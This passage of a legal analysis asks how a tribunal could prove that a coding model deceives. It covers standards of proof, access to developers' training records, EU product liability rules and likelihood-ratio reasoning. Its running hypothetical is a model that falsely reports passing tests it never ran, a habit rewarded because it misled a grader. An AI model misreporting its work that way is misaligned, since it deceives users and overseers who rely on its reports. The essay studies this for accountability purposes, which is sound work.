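Even a well-kept archive may leave a tribunal unsure why the coding model reported tests it had never run. The burden of proof then determines who loses, and the standard of proof determines how sure the tribunal must be for the bank to win.

### Burdens and standards

In most legal systems, the party that makes an accusation must prove it. The bank must first produce enough evidence for the tribunal to take its claim seriously, and must persuade the tribunal at the end. The burden of producing evidence can move back and forth. If the bank presents scores that are higher for false reports than for honest ones, the developer will probably lose unless it presents evidence in reply.

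Ordinary civil cases use the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The claim must be more likely true than not, or above 50%. For some graver civil claims, including fraud in many states, American courts require clear and convincing evidence, which means the claim must be highly probable. Courts avoid giving this standard a number, but lawyers who give one often choose 75% or 80%. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which people commonly put above 90%. The International Court of Justice is similarly strict about genocide, where intent must be the only reasonable inference from a state's conduct.

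English civil courts have no middle standard. In a 2008 child protection case, the House of Lords held that even serious allegations need only be proved on the balance of probabilities. The same evidence could therefore prove fraud in London but not in New York.

If the tribunal were 80% sure of each of the bank's four propositions, and they were independent, it would be only 41% sure that all four were true. Courts usually consider each element of a claim separately and don't multiply the probabilities, which favours the accuser.

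### Access that requires evidence, and evidence that requires access

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines court disputes over AI and older automated systems. It finds that many claims stall before trial because a claimant has to justify her request for a company's records, and often only the records contain the justification. The company can also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, invade users' privacy or cost too much.

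Cen and colleagues list seven things that developers usually have and claimants lack: the model, its data, documents about design decisions, logs of its use, expertise, computing power, and infrastructure (the software tools for building and testing models). They think people pay too little attention to the last three. In the bank's case, the reward log would be of little use without an expert to interpret it and machines to run the old grader.

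Their clearest evidence comes from TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sample is if a particular person contributed to it than if that person did not. Criminal defendants have repeatedly asked for the source code so that their experts could look for errors. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court refused such a request, reasoning that the defence expert already understood the method from patents and published articles, which weakened her claim that she needed the code.

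In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court reached the opposite result. The company or law enforcement agencies had run 35 of the 36 validation studies, and the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers. All the studies also predated the version used in the case. The company had offered an inspection, but only under video surveillance, with handwritten notes and an automatic $1 million penalty. The court ordered the company to produce the code under a protective order.

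The defendant in *Pickett* could also point to FST, a rival program. Another court had ordered the release of FST's code, and an audit found that the program silently left some of the DNA data out of its calculation. No validation study had revealed this. Similarly, the bank could cite experiments on open models to explain why a general description of training isn't enough. For example, the sycophancy in OLMo 3 came from a choice of teachers that looked harmless on paper.

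Courts refused access in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele disputes that Cen and colleagues identified, under several legal tests for scientific evidence. Those were criminal cases about one company's product, so the proportion doesn't apply to a civil claim by a bank. But all three successful defendants relied on errors found in comparable software, which suggests that independent research on other models could help a claimant obtain a developer's records.

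### A test for disputes over access

Cen and colleagues propose a test in three steps.

1. The judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove her claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has.
2. The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk to the developer. The result must be at least as high as the same ratio for a baseline, which is the least access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim.
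3. The developer may offer a substitute, such as a supervised search, if it is equally useful for proving the claim and has at least as good a ratio.

Benefit here means what it would cost the claimant to reproduce the access herself, and risk means the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability. In the bank's case, the baseline might be having the archived grader rescore 1,000 tasks with and without the command log. Suppose building an equivalent system would cost the bank $2 million, and running the old grader exposes the developer to an expected loss of $50,000. The ratio of benefit to risk is then 40. Copies of every checkpoint might be worth $60 million, but a 1% chance of a leak that costs $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million. The ratio for the checkpoints is only 6, so the bank would get the rescoring but not the checkpoints.

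What the bank must prove depends on how legislators wrote the rule. If the rule prohibits false reports whatever their cause, the bank can support its claim by prompting the model and reproducing the false reports. If the rule requires purpose, the bank also needs the grader and the scores from training. A purpose requirement therefore makes the claim harder to prove but gives the bank a stronger argument for seeing the training records.

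The test has weaknesses. The developer knows far more than the judge about the risk of a leak and has a strong reason to exaggerate it. A record can also be expensive to reproduce without proving much. And to apply the first step, a judge has to predict what unseen records could prove, so part of the original problem remains.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

A claimant needs less evidence to obtain records under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products. The directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

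Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant both faces excessive difficulties in proving them, for instance because of technical complexity, and shows that what she cannot prove is at least likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

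The bank itself could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Suppose instead the model repairs a backup program for a private user and falsely reports that the tests passed, and she loses ten years of family photographs. The false report and the session's command log should make her claim plausible. If the developer then defied an order to disclose its reward log, the court would presume that the software was defective.

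The court would not presume that training had selected the report for misleading her, because liability under the directive does not depend on fault and the directive therefore contains no presumption about purpose. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have come closer to providing one. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims about AI. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) recounts that the European Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025.

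Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the product liability rules into national law, and many were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished and that 13 countries had made no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Until a country passes its law, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

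Germany went further than the directive in some respects. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, and that an independent expert can examine training data or source code while the opposing side has access only through its lawyers. However, a third party may refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and refusing creates no presumption against the defendant. If the user had sued a company that fine-tuned and sold the model, the original developer could therefore keep its reward log secret. If the developer is itself the defendant, a court can make it compile new documents from information it already has, which could presumably include a table of scores for false and honest reports. A&O Shearman traces this duty to the directive's preamble, so it should not be limited to Germany.

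Manufacturers object that such rules effectively reverse the burden of proof. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that the presumptions might significantly erode the claimant's burden in practice, and Finland and Sweden have made them easier to obtain by dropping the word "excessive". The objection is weak when the developer has the records, because it can rebut the presumption by producing them, but stronger when the developer lost them innocently. Article 9 may already protect such a developer, since it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". That reading would also make a developer that deletes its logs early safer than one that keeps them and refuses to hand them over, unless another law requires it to keep them.

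### The odds in the bank's case

A tribunal can use likelihood ratios to combine different kinds of evidence about the coding model. For each finding, it divides the probability of the finding if the accusation is true by its probability if the accusation is false. It then multiplies its starting odds by the result. All the figures below are invented.

The accusation is that training selected the false reports because they misled the grader, and that the model still writes them for that reason. The tribunal starts at odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, perhaps because one in five similar habits has had such a history. The investigator then finds that false reports scored higher than honest ones, but no longer did so once the grader received the command log. Suppose she would find this in 60% of models with the alleged history and in 10% of other models, where the grader was misled but the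 scores did not produce the habit. The likelihood ratio is then 6.

An attribution expert also traces the habit to rollouts in which the grader could not see the log. She would get this result for 50% of models with the alleged history and 25% of the others, so the ratio is 2. The odds become

¼ × 6 × 2 = 3, or 3 to 1,

which is a probability of 75%. That satisfies the balance of probabilities. It is probably too low for clear and convincing evidence and certainly too low for proof beyond reasonable doubt. To reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the bank would need another finding with a ratio above 6. Retraining the model with a grader that receives the log might provide one, because it tests directly whether the scores produced the habit.

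The calculation assumes that the two findings are independent, but a gradient method can pick out rollouts simply because their rewards differed from those of the rest of the group. The attribution expert has then rediscovered the difference in rewards that the investigator already reported. To avoid counting it twice, the tribunal should ask how much more probable the attribution result is if the accusation is true than if it is false, given the result of the reward comparison. The answer is the second ratio, which is 1 if attribution adds nothing.

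| Starting odds | Independent findings (6 × 2) | Partly overlapping (6 × 1.2) | Same finding twice (6 × 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 75% | 64% | 60% |
| 1 to 9 | 57% | 44% | 40% |

With starting odds of 1 to 4, the bank wins on the balance of probabilities in every column. With starting odds of 1 to 9, it wins only if the findings are independent, so the developer's lawyer should focus on how the attribution method works.

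The ratios also need a basis. The court in *Pickett* noted that nobody can check a single likelihood ratio against the truth, since each defendant has only one sample and one result. The bank's expert has the same problem with a single model. She could estimate her ratios by training many small models, some with a grader that false reports can mislead and others on examples of the habit, and counting how often her method gives each result in each group. Without such trials, the 6 and the 2 are only opinions expressed as numbers. Writing them down still helps the tribunal notice when it is counting the same evidence twice.

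### When the records are missing

Cen and colleagues describe several cases in which records were missing for different reasons. Canada's immigration department routinely deleted the spreadsheets its officers used every day. A court doubted that this was best practice but ordered no change. Idaho's welfare department could not disclose tests of its budget tool because it had never run any. In Michigan, where an automated system wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud, several contractors' mailboxes had disappeared, some after the state should have stopped deleting them.

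How much a gap in the records proves depends on how common such gaps are among innocent developers. Suppose the bank's developer has deleted its rollouts, so neither of the earlier findings is available. Suppose 80% of developers, guilty or innocent, delete rollouts routinely, and 30% of the remaining guilty developers delete them to hide evidence. Rollouts would then be missing for 86% of guilty developers and 80% of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.075, so the missing rollouts raise the probability of guilt only from 20% to 21%.

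If a law required developers to keep rollout logs and only 5% lost them by accident, the logs would be missing for 33.5% of guilty developers and 5% of innocent ones. Guilty developers would be 6.7 times as likely to have missing logs, so the missing logs alone would raise the probability of guilt from 20% to 63%. A duty to keep records therefore has an effect even when a developer breaks it, because it makes a missing record suspicious.

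A tribunal that draws an adverse inference concludes that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that controlled it. US federal courts reserve the strongest version for parties that meant to deprive the other side of electronic evidence. The usual objection is that the accuser may do better without the records than she would have done with them. A tribunal can reduce this risk by limiting the inference to the question the record would have answered. If the developer destroyed the only description of what its grader could see, the tribunal could infer that the grader had no command log, but it should not infer that anyone at the company wanted the model to lie.

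Cen and colleagues would let a developer that values secrecy enough accept an adverse inference instead of granting access to its records. This is reasonable in a single dispute, but a large company might accept defeat in a small case to keep its records from hundreds of later claimants. A tribunal should therefore be slow to allow this choice when the same model has many customers.

A more drastic remedy is to make whoever holds the archive prove its own innocence. Courts already relax the burden of producing evidence in some accident cases, where the defendant is much better placed to explain what happened. But shifting the full burden of proof would either change very little or go too far. In the bank's case, the probability of guilt was 20% before anyone opened the archive, so the developer could argue that its innocence was already more likely than not. If the tribunal refused to consider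 that figure, every developer that had innocently lost its logs would lose its case too.

A better rule would shift only the burden of producing evidence, and only after the accuser has shown a pattern. The bank might prove that false reports are common when the reader has no command log and rare when she has one. The developer would then have to produce the grader and the scores, or explain why it can't. The bank would still have the burden of persuading the tribunal.

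A court can also stop the use of a system without ordering disclosure of trade secrets. Houston's school district had used a secret algorithm to decide which teachers to dismiss, and the teachers could not check their scores. According to Cen and colleagues, the judge declined to order disclosure of the vendor's trade secrets and wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy. A regulator could bar the coding model from certifying its own repairs until the developer shows how it rewarded test reports. This would protect later customers without a finding of deception, but it wouldn't compensate the bank.

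### Whether a rule should require purpose

These difficulties are an argument for rules that do not depend on purpose. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that laws that depend on intention could leave AI users immune from liability, because AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. They propose two substitutes. Where a rule requires an intention, the law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a guilty state of mind for a person or company, the test should be whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program behaved reasonably.

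Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the law often considers a person's state of mind in order to protect liberty, and a program has no liberty to protect. For example, an American public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, because an easier test would frighten people out of honest debate. A program cannot be frightened into silence. They also argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

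They would treat a model that invents crimes about a real person as a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, filter and test the outputs, and warn users about remaining risks. In the bank's case, the tribunal would ask whether a careful developer would have rewarded test reports with a grader that could not see the tests. It would need the grader's instructions and the June audit, but no likelihood ratios. Missing records would also be less of an obstacle. A developer that had never tested for false reports could not benefit from having no results to disclose, because its failure to test would be evidence of carelessness.

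A rule based only on effect, like the Australian law Trivago broke, would be simpler still, because the bank would not need the grader's instructions or the audit either.

This argument seems right for compensation and safety. The bank's loss is the same whether the model was rewarded for misleading graders or copied a closing line from honest programmers. But a rule that ignores purpose cannot separate deception from error. If the law presumed that a model intends every foreseeable error, the public could not tell from the word "deception" which models had learned to mislead.

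In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) reply to Ayres and Balkin that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find intent. Courts infer it from conduct, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay see intent as a legal tool for separating deliberate wrongdoing from accidents and matching the sanction to the blame. They would apply it to AI systems without treating the systems as legal persons, and would hold the people and companies behind them responsible.

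This defence shows that a purpose requirement is possible, but not that a history of selection should satisfy it. A better reason to examine that history is that it predicts what the model will do next. A phrase the model copied from training examples will turn up whether or not anyone can check it. A habit that training selected because it misled graders is likely to be most common where checking is hardest, so a spot check with the command log open would underestimate it. Better examples may fix the copied phrase, but the selected habit may return until the developer changes the grader.

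Legislators could set a low threshold of proof for compensation and a higher one for an accusation of deception, which carries heavier penalties.

| Finding | What the accuser must prove | Standard | If training records are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless release | The false report caused harm that reasonable design or testing would have prevented | Balance of probabilities | The gap counts against a developer that should have kept or made the records |
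| Deceptive system | Training selected the reports because they misled, and the model still writes them for that reason | Clear and convincing evidence | The tribunal may infer only what the missing record would have settled |
| Deliberate deception by the developer | The developer chose or kept the reward in order to benefit from false beliefs | Clear and convincing evidence, or the criminal standard for a crime | No inference of purpose, unless the developer destroyed the records to hide it |

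With a probability of 75% and the June audit in evidence, the bank would probably recover its losses for a careless release, but probably not get a finding that the system was deceptive unless it could also pay for the retraining.
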